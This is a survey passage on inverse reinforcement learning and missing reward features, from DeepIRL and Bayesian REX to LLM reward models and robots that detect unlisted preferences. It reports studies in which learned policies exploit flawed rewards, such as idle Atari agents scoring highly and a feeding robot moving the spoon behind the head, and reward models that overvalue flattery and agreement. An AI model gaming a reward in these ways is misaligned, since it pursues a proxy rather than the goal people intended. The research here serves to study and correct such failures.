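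Polynomials suit some missing features better than conjunctions do. The squared horizontal distance between the coffee cup and the laptop is a weighted sum of six products of their coordinates, so a learner with quadratic candidates could represent it without anyone defining "distance to laptop". But 27 position coordinates produce 405 candidates, and the selection rule tests each one separately, so it cannot identify these six as a group. Polynomials also fit poorly when a preference applies only within a fixed radius, like the rule in objectworld, because no low-order polynomial can reproduce the sharp step at the boundary.

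### Measuring the gap, or dropping the list

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the designer's features and looks for the reward that explains the expert while lying as close as possible to their span, much as FIRL's optimisation step does. The remaining distance measures how much of that reward the features cannot express, but it does not identify the missing feature. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as program code, which keeps it readable and allows far more than conjunctions or polynomials.

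*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers features without a set of candidates. It models an agent whose priorities change over time, so the reward is a sum of a few fixed features with shifting weights. The rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each state and action and a column for each moment. Two features are enough to generate the whole table, and factoring it yields both the features and their weights. In a simulation with two features, one of them for a home state, the method recovered both more cleanly than an earlier algorithm.

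The factors are not unique, however. Features u₁ and u₂ with weights w₁ and w₂ give the same reward as u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ with weights (w₁ + w₂)/2 and (w₁ − w₂)/2. The experimenters therefore aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. With a real person, the true features are not available for alignment, so a learner could recover the right span but present "home" only as part of two mixtures that the person would not recognise.

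## Learned feature layers in neural networks, from 2015

Conjunctions, kernels and polynomials each fix the general shape of a new feature in advance. A neural network fixes much less, and it learns its features and their weights together. Wulfmeier and colleagues brought this idea into IRL in 2015 with maximum entropy deep IRL, or DeepIRL. Later methods extended it to real robots and to video-game screens. The drawback of this flexibility is that many different networks can explain the same behaviour, and some of them respond to the wrong property of the state.

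### Visit counts as the training signal

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the rectifier max(0, x). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last output is the state's reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run every state's inputs through the network to get a reward for each state.
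2. Solve the planning problem for that reward, which gives the maximum entropy policy.
3. Follow the policy forward from the starting states to find how often it visits each state on average.
4. Compare these visits with the expert's, and adjust the network to raise the reward of states the expert visits more often and lower the reward of states the expert visits less often.

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights θ is

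∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]] ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where μ_D(s) counts the expert's visits to state s and E[μ(s)] is the number the model expects. If the expert visits a cell three times and the model expects one visit, the cell's error signal is 2. Backpropagation, the standard training technique for neural networks, applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. It finds how much each weight affects the cell's reward, and the weight then changes in proportion to that effect and the error signal. Wulfmeier and colleagues also penalised large weights, a practice known as weight decay.

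### The last hidden layer as a feature list

The final step of the network is a weighted sum,

r(s) = w·h(s) + b,

where h(s) holds the outputs of the last hidden layer and b is a constant. This is the usual linear reward with h in place of the designer's φ. The gradient for w is the expert's totals of h minus the totals the model expects, exactly as in maximum entropy IRL, and a network without hidden layers is the linear method itself. With hidden layers, the error signal also reaches the weights that define h, so the features change along with the reward.

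A single rectifier can compute "A and B", the composite feature needed in objectworld. If A and B are each 0 or 1, max(0, A + B − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The advantage over conjunctions is larger in binaryworld, where the reward is 1 if exactly four of nine dots are blue and −1 if exactly five are. Let n be the number of blue dots, which is just the sum of the nine inputs. The reward is then

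max(0, n−3) − 3 max(0, n−4) + 3 max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6).

This gives 1 for four blue dots, 2 − 3 = −1 for five, and 0 for any other number. Four hidden units therefore replace 252 conjunctions. These weights show only that a small network can represent the reward, and training may not find them.

Deep Gaussian processes also learn an intermediate layer, but their predictions depend on stored inducing points. The time a trained neural network takes to compute a reward doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations.

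### How many demonstrations the network needs

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared DeepIRL, a network with two hidden layers, with GPIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL. Their simulated expert took random actions 30 per cent of the time. On objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations. DeepIRL needed more demonstrations, but then matched GPIRL on both training and transfer grids. With two colours and 64 demonstrations, both methods reconstructed the reward much better than linear maximum entropy IRL. DeepIRL overfitted slightly more than GPIRL as the number of distractor colours grew.

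On binaryworld, DeepIRL reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, while GPIRL gave correct rewards to some of the dot patterns it had encountered and inaccurate rewards to new ones. GPIRL needed more demonstrations because it had to learn about the 512 possible patterns largely one by one.

The similarity assumption in GPIRL's kernel explains both results. It reduces the data needed in objectworld but misleads the learner in binaryworld. A neural network relies less on similarity, so it needs more data where the kernel's assumption is right.

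In these tests the designer still supplied distances or the colours of neighbouring dots. Wulfmeier and colleagues removed these features in a further experiment, where the input for each cell recorded only which objects were in that cell, so the network had to learn the spatial relations with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each cell's outputs from a small block of cells around it and uses the same weights everywhere on the grid, so a pattern learned in one part of the grid also applies in the rest.

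The first two of the network's five layers used blocks of 3 by 3 cells. Together, they let a cell's reward depend on the 5 by 5 block around it, which includes every object closer than 3 cells. The network could construct both "closer than 3 to colour 1" and "closer than 2 to colour 2" from the raw grid. It needed more demonstrations than with supplied features, but its performance converged towards the same level. It could not exceed that level, because the experimenters had defined the true reward through the supplied features.

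The experiment therefore recovers an unmeasured feature, but with convolution the designer has to assume where the relevant information lies instead of listing the features. If the expert cared about an object ten cells away, a network limited to 5-by-5 blocks could not represent that preference, however many demonstrations it received. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) applies the same approach to docking a ship. One convolutional block extracts features from sensor data, and another combines them with the vessel's motion to produce a map of rewards.

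### Robots with unknown dynamics

DeepIRL needs the transition probabilities, and it solves the planning problem over all the states in every round. Neither is practical for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples of the robot's own behaviour. They learned a cost c, under which a trajectory τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. Because nobody can add up all possible trajectories to find Z, they estimated it as

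Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ),

where τ₁, …, τ_M are sampled trajectories and q is the distribution that generated them. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the sampler produces unusually often.

The learner then lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, giving the most weight to samples that are currently low-cost. For example, two samples with costs of 1 and 3 that were equally likely under q receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

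The estimate of Z is poor if the sampler misses the lowest-cost trajectories, since they contribute most to Z. Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler while learning the cost. The robot tries the task with its current controller, and the algorithm updates the cost and then slightly improves the controller under the new cost. If the controller finds a low-cost trajectory that no person would demonstrate, that trajectory gets a large weight and the next update raises its cost.

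The cost network had two hidden layers, followed by 20 or 100 learned features whose squares and products made up the cost. The network had up to 16,000 parameters, so many different costs could fit the data. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to limit the choice. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other discourages the cost from rising during a demonstration, on the assumption that people make steady progress towards a goal. Both constrain how the cost changes over time, so they can't separate two properties of the state that change together.

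They tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. One task was to place a plate gently in a rack. A hand-written cost function had previously produced motions so aggressive that they cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to find by camera. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also uses samples but doesn't improve its sampler.

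| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained while learning the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

The hidden layers were necessary for pouring, where the robot must keep its cup upright until it reaches the target and then tip it. But the last column is the better test of whether the cost captures the task, and the success rate there fell to 34 per cent. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the controller and discarding the cost in such cases. That is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, but it gives up on recovering a reward that works elsewhere.

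They also tried to learn the cost directly from camera pixels, but the problem was too underdetermined. The successful version used visual features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The autoencoder had learned these features without any information about the task's cost.

### Features learned before the reward

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made this kind of pretraining the main source of features. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better. A network compresses four successive frames of an Atari game into 64 numbers, φ(s). It trains on several prediction tasks at once:

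- which action the player took between two successive states;
- what the next state will look like after a given action;
- how much time separates two states of the same demonstration;
- the original frames, reconstructed from the 64 numbers;
- which of two demonstrations ranks higher.

All but the last are self-supervised, meaning the recordings contain the right answers. Each task favours different information. For example, predicting the player's action requires attention to the player's own movement, and predicting elapsed time requires attention to long-term progress.

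Brown and colleagues then froze the network and fitted a linear reward w·φ(s) on top. With Φᵢ as the total of φ along demonstration i, the model gives the probability that demonstration j ranks above i as

exp(βw·Φⱼ) / (exp(βw·Φᵢ) + exp(βw·Φⱼ)),

where β expresses confidence in the rankings. The totals never change once the features are frozen, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications and no planning. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples of w in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

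The method learned rewards from 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, which gave 66 ranked pairs. Policies trained on these rewards outscored the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the learned policy scored about 390. The next table shows how much each part of the pretraining contributed. Brown and colleagues trained policies on both the average of the sampled rewards and the single most probable reward, and the table gives the higher of the two scores.

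| Game | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Self-supervised features alone failed completely in Enduro and did badly in Beam Rider, so features that predict how a game unfolds don't necessarily matter to the player. Adding the self-supervised features to the ranking task helped in three games and hurt in two. The benefit in Enduro is unreliable, because the lower of the two scores with combined pretraining was only 135.

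Once the layer is frozen, no choice of w can give different rewards to two screens that produce the same 64 numbers. The features φ now come from pretraining instead of from a designer, but they can still leave out something the reward depends on.

### Fitting the data with the wrong feature

Even when a layer contains the right feature, the learned reward may depend heavily on something else. Suppose x is the right feature and another input, z, equals it in every training state. The rewards 2x, 2z and x + z are then identical on all the training data. Weight decay favors x + z because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2². If z stops matching x in a new environment, half of the reward's weight is on the wrong feature. A sparsity penalty would put all the weight on one input but would not favor x over z. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a neural method, accordingly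 claims to recover rewards compatible with the demonstrations and its own assumptions, rather than a unique true reward.

The 2015 benchmarks, objectworld and binaryworld, could not reveal this problem because they place their colours at random, so no distractor reliably correlates with a relevant feature. In real data, such correlations are common. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

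Game length played a similar role in Bayesian REX. Better players of Beam Rider survive longer, so a reward that is slightly positive at every step ranks the demonstrations correctly. A policy that did nothing survived until the emulator stopped after 99,994 steps. Its predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players, but its true score was zero. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a barrier without shooting also had a higher predicted return than one who shot at every other column of aliens, until Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game.

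In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and generated trajectories of varying quality by making between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions random. They then paired the trajectories and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained a network with two hidden layers to learn a reward from 780, 7,140 or 52,326 of these comparisons, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The network's inputs contained everything the true reward depended on.

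| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (largest dataset) | Success: 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were correct on almost all new pairs, yet the policies trained on them mostly failed. With the largest dataset, each learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the expert, so poor policy training did not cause the failures.

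The failures had different causes. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the new policy spun the arm far faster than any training trajectory had, and rotation then affected the reward more than the distance to the target did. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance.

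Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with the feeding task, where the network learned the wrong reward from a relevant input. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the training data had negative x, where −|x| equals x, so the network learned something close to x. This gave the robot more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

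Scratching required a composite feature because a scratch counted only if the tool touched the target, had moved far enough since the previous contact, and did not press too hard. The network received the measurements for all three conditions but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, more capacity and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues supplied a ready-made "scratched" indicator.

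They also tested the effect of an unrecorded feature by hiding the information about the food from the reward network. The success rate fell from 97.3 per cent with the fully informed reward to 4.0 per cent, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also lacked this information still succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

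These experiments compared fixed trajectories, so they are an imperfect test of DeepIRL and guided cost learning. Both methods repeatedly check what the agent would do under the current reward. A policy that moved the spoon behind the head would visit states the expert never visits, and the next update would lower the reward for those states. This protects against shortcuts available in the training environment, unless the shortcut and the real goal coincide there, as with the laptop that never moves.

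### More data, larger networks and other remedies

More comparisons of the same kind helped a great deal in the feeding task but barely in the other two. In HalfCheetah, the two larger datasets were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, and a simpler reward leaves less room for the model to learn a correlated feature instead.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect optimal behaviour. A larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training states (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that policy training reached (0.707 against 0.598).

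Data that break the correlation should help more than extra data that repeat it. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added two ranked trajectories, one from a high-scoring policy and one from a policy that never released the ball. The idle policy's predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0, below all the others. In Seaquest, adding one trajectory corrected the idle policy's ranking. These corrections address a shortcut the experimenters had already found, and a policy trained on the corrected reward might find another.

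Tien and colleagues tried to find new shortcuts automatically. They repeatedly trained a policy, compared ten of its trajectories with the earlier ones and updated the reward. After 50 rounds, the reward still ranked new pairs accurately, but the policies performed poorly. They also penalised the policy for leaving the states in the training data, which made the results worse because the policy learned to exploit errors in the penalty.

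Pretraining can preserve a relevant feature that the network would not have learned from the rankings alone, but it also preserves features that merely correlate with relevant ones. In Breakout, for example, several of the learned features tracked how much time had passed.

Better regularisation has had some success in the related problem of training policies to copy an expert directly, without learning a reward. In the tests in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal in training and none at test time. The proposed regulariser reduced the error from 7.0 to 3.2 for a standard network and from 5.2 to 2.7 for a diffusion policy, while every other regulariser tested did worse than using none. Whether it would also help with learned rewards is an open question.

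People can also supply information that the data lack. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people give a reason with each preference, such as "avoids collisions". The method turns the reason into a direction in the network's feature space and trains the reward to depend mainly on features along that direction. Its rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines' when the correlations changed, and its policies performed up to twice as well in new tasks. *GIFT* (2026) similarly ties a robot's reward to the person's high-level intent instead of to correlations in the training environment. Other methods ask people to teach a feature directly, as Bobu and colleagues did with their robot arm, or use a language model to mask irrelevant inputs.

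### Reward models for language models

The largest learned rewards today are used to train language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a decision process without a known reward. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the transitions are known exactly. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers learn the reward from human data, usually by training a neural network on people's choices between pairs of responses. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so the network may learn any that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

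*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests five properties that such networks may overvalue: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5 per cent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 per cent of the time. For vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases. Further training on examples designed to break the correlations between these properties and preferred responses reduced the average miscalibration by only 6.9 per cent. The remedy is the same as adding Atari trajectories, but its effect was much smaller, perhaps because the correlations occur throughout the dataset.

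*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the feature layer into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length and style, and then tries to make the reward insensitive to the second group. This requires a way to decide which group a property belongs to, and that can depend on the request. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models usually rely on several correlated properties at once, so suppressing one can lead training to make the model rely more on the others. It cites an experiment in which two ways of correcting for length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. For those prompts, length was part of what people wanted or closely tied to it, so the right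 feature combines length with the kind of request.

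## How a learner detects that a feature is missing, from 2018

A learner can fit the demonstrations well and still be missing features. FIRL looked for states that its current features fitted badly. Work from 2018 onwards addresses the more general problem of how a learner can detect that a person is responding to something outside the span of its features.

Detecting a missing feature matters most when a robot learns from corrections, because each correction changes its behaviour immediately. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's features include its height above the table but not its distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm slightly. Of the robot's features, only height changed, so the robot infers that the person wants the arm lower and moves closer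 to the table for the rest of the task.

The usual update rule makes this mistake unavoidable. The robot plans a path ξ_R that minimises the cost θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the path and θ holds the weights. If a push bends the path into ξ_H, the new weights are

θ′ = θ − α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)],

where α sets the size of the step. A push that lowers the total height by 3 raises the cost of height by 3α, whatever the person's reason for pushing. A Bayesian learner that tracks its uncertainty about the weights has the same problem, because it considers only which weights are right and not whether any of them are.

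### Confidence in a push

Bobu and colleagues used the same Boltzmann model of an imperfect person as BNP-FIRL. They estimated its rationality parameter, here called β, from the person's input, whereas designers usually fix it in advance. The estimate is low when the input looks close to random under every choice of weights. In that case the features probably can't explain the input, so a low β means low confidence in the feature list.

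Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a fuller derivation. The probability of a push u is

P(u|θ,β) ∝ exp(−β[θ·Φ(ξ_H) + λ‖u‖²]),

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push and λ is the cost of effort. The person trades a better path against the effort of pushing. Estimating β and θ together takes too long while the arm is moving, so the method compares each push only with other pushes that would have had the same effect on the features. The term θ·Φ(ξ_H) is identical for all of them and cancels, which leaves only effort.

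Let u\* be the smallest push with the same feature effect. Approximating the distribution by a normal curve around u\* gives

log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant,

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Confidence is therefore inversely proportional to the effort that had no effect on the listed features.

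For example, suppose height is the only listed feature and only the downward part of a push changes it. One person's push has a squared size of 100, and the most efficient push with the same effect has a squared size of 96. The gap is 4, and the push is about 12 degrees from straight down. Another person pushes equally hard, but the most efficient equivalent has a squared size of 25, so the gap is 75 and the push is 60 degrees from straight down. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the confidence estimates are 0.25 for the first push and about 0.013 for the second, which is about 19 times lower. The second person was probably trying to change something other than height.

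The robot still needs to know which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot's list contained the feature the person was correcting. They then fitted a distribution of β̂ for each case, separately for each feature. The robot uses these distributions to calculate the probability p that its features explain a new push. It multiplies the usual weight change by p, so the weights change less when its features are less likely to explain the push.

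The calibration data came from 12 people, who each corrected a moving arm's height, its distance from them or the tilt of its cup. Bobu and colleagues varied the robot's feature list in the analysis, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. The estimates were significantly higher when the list contained the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes had values near zero, while explained ones varied widely because some people pushed more accurately than others. A high value is therefore stronger evidence of a present feature than a low value is of a missing one.

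In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. They saw the desired path first, so the experimenters knew the true objective. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought the features of its path significantly closer to those of the desired path (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, it performed about equally well with or without estimating β (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

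Those ratings fit the method, which stops the robot from learning a false preference about height but doesn't teach it to stay away from people. In later work, Bobu and colleagues had the robot respond to low confidence by asking the person to teach the missing feature.

### Confidence in a demonstration

A full demonstration gives more evidence than a push, and Haug and colleagues explained why it should reveal a missing feature. They proved, under a smoothness assumption, that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the true reward looks suboptimal for every reward the learner can express.

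In their example, the learner observes only the middle cell in a row of five. An expert who starts on the left crosses that cell once on the way to the right-hand end. If the cell had a positive reward, the expert should keep returning to it, and if it had a negative reward, the expert should have stayed on the left. Only a reward of zero is consistent with the expert's path, but a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

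For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues could estimate β and the weights together because the calculation doesn't have to keep up with a moving robot. The learner starts with a belief b(θ,β) over pairs of weights and confidence values. After a demonstration ξ, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ,β) ∝ b(θ,β) exp(−βθ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ_ζ exp(−βθ·Φ(ζ)),

where the sum runs over the alternative trajectories ζ. All weight vectors have length 1, because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise leave every probability unchanged. The implementation considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and it used 1,500 sampled trajectories for the sum.

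Suppose, for example, that there are three possible trajectories, with costs of 0, 1 and 2 in some order under each weight vector. If the demonstrated trajectory has a cost of 1 under every weight vector, its probability is 0.33 when β is 0 but only 0.05 when β is 3, so the belief moves towards low confidence. If some weight vector instead gives it a cost of 0, its probability under that vector is 0.95 when β is 3, so the belief moves towards that vector and high confidence.

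Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of its motion, its distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. When confidence is low for every weight vector, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input.

| What people tried to do | Feature listed? | Result for one demonstration | Result for all 12 together |
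|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, lower confidence |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence for all weights | Even lower confidence |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some paths, low for others | Low confidence, slightly higher for the laptop feature |

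### False alarms and misses

The table task produced a false alarm. The robot's feature was the sum of the cup's distances from the table along the path, so the best path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which is more natural. A single such demonstration looked suboptimal even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved the problem here because they supported the same weights.

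Clumsiness can have the same effect. Two people trying to avoid the laptop came too close to it, and their demonstrations lowered the combined confidence to about 1, from a peak of about 100 for the best single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, so a person who consistently makes the same kind of mistake may appear to have an unlisted preference.

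Another weakness of the formula for pushes is that it depends on the absolute gap in effort. If someone pushes twice as hard in the same direction, and the most efficient push also doubles, the squared sizes in the first example become 400 and 384. The gap grows from 4 to 16 and confidence falls to a quarter of its previous value, although the direction of the push hasn't changed. Calibration can allow for the usual strength of the people in the sample, but an unusually strong person may still cause false alarms.

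The robot fails to detect a missing feature when a listed feature explains the input by coincidence. From the second starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop, so the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths passed close to the laptop and gave low confidence, so varied demonstrations can expose the mistake. If every path happened to avoid both, β would stay high and the robot would keep its wrong explanation.

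A learner is more likely to overlook a missing feature when its reward model is more flexible. A three-feature reward can explain few paths by accident, but a large neural network can fit a reward that makes almost any single demonstration look good. Bobu and colleagues expected that detection would then require much more varied data, so that no wrong reward could explain all of it. Confidence estimates are therefore least reliable for the learned feature layers that best represent complicated preferences.

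### A teacher who supplies the missing features

A teacher can detect the missing feature for the learner. Haug and colleagues considered a teacher who knows both the true reward and which features the learner can observe. The teacher calculates how much each available feature would reduce the teaching risk and supplies the one that reduces it most. The learner then trains on demonstrations with the added feature, and the process repeats.

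In the five-cell example, letting the learner observe the fourth cell would lower the teaching risk only from 1 to about 0.95. Either end cell would lower it much more, so the teacher starts with one of those. Adding the opposite end cell next lowers the risk to about 0.45. The order depends on the size of the true weights, because a learner loses most by overlooking the best and worst cells.

Haug and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features, one for each 2-by-2 block, and averaged the results over 100 experiments. The teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. Choosing by teaching risk worked significantly better than choosing at random. A third method simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and chose the one that gave the best performance. It did slightly better than teaching risk but took far longer and required knowing the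 learner's algorithm.

The teaching risk is a worst-case measure, and learners often performed well even when it was high. This was more common when the discount factor was close to 1, because a learner that knows one good place can then take a long journey to reach it and still do well. A high teaching risk therefore means that a serious failure is possible but not certain.

The main obstacle to using this method is that the teacher needs the true weights to rank the features, and those weights are what IRL is supposed to find. Someone could still use the same reasoning informally, by first telling the learner about whatever would cause the most harm if it went unnoticed.

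### Features that demonstrations cover poorly

Bad behaviour can also come from a feature that is on the list but underspecified. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control that distance.

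Merker and colleagues modelled this by replacing the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature:

P(τ|θ,β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where τ is a trajectory, φᵢ(τ) is its total of feature i, and βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to that feature. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. A person who cares about the laptop but paid no attention to it (θᵢ = 5, βᵢ = 0) therefore behaves just like one who paid attention but doesn't care (θᵢ = 0, βᵢ = 5). No analysis of the same demonstrations can separate the two.

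ASQ decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature should vary little if the demonstrator controls it carefully and more if they neglect it. Because each feature has its own scale, the method simulates demonstrators who either optimise or ignore the feature and records how much it varies in each case. It then compares the real demonstrations with these records and selects the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation. Before this comparison, a language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, since these would also vary widely.

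The robot names the selected feature in plain language, such as "I am uncertain about distance to the laptop," and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. ASQ gives the two sets of demonstrations different values of βᵢ, so that the original set counts heavily for the features the person controlled and the new set for the feature the robot named. Without this weighting, the careless early paths past the laptop would count as evidence that the person doesn't care about the distance to it.

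In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, ASQ usually recovered the reward faster than requests about random features did. The advantage was smaller for distance from the table because paths that satisfied the other preferences often stayed low anyway, which shows that a poorly demonstrated feature doesn't always cause bad behaviour.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, performed the task so that people could see its mistakes, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features: distance from a person and from a laptop. The researchers told everyone in advance that both features mattered. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the explanations but not the detection method.

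The table gives the average change in true reward, as a fraction of the range across the test trajectories.

| Request for demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot performs the task first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature, with weighting | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, without weighting | −0.017 |

Naming the feature improved the reward only when combined with the weighting. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore gives little evidence that the explanations alone produced better demonstrations. The explanations more clearly help by justifying the weighting, because the robot can reasonably assume that people attended to the feature it named. Participants who received an explanation mostly reported emphasising that feature, whereas those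 who watched the robot's performance often misidentified the problem. The explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and equal numbers of participants preferred the explanation and the performance.

### Questions in place of more demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration relies on someone who has already had trouble demonstrating the preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. It chooses the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights.

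The robot's choice of questions depends on what it already believes. If the demonstrations didn't account for the laptop, the robot may be wrongly confident that the laptop doesn't matter and waste early questions on other features. The method therefore uses ASQ's diagnosis to adjust the robot's beliefs. It keeps the estimates for features the demonstrations covered well, discards those for underspecified features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so the robot selects trajectories that differ in them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on when answering.

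In two simulated tasks, compared with standard preference learning, the edited belief increased the recovered reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when a robot carrying a utensil was uncertain about both its distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Merker and colleagues also tested the edited belief and the explanations in a study of 12 people. Each person tried all four combinations of standard or edited belief, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions for each of two underspecified features. The edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. As in the earlier study, the researchers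 gave the robot the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, where the robot made its own diagnosis, it sometimes discarded a good estimate by mistake and started from a worse reward.

Explanations can also narrow a person's attention too much. When the simulated people considered only the laptop, their answers showed how they felt about it but not how much height or tilt they would give up to avoid it. With one underspecified feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggested widening the explanation once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but left this to future work.

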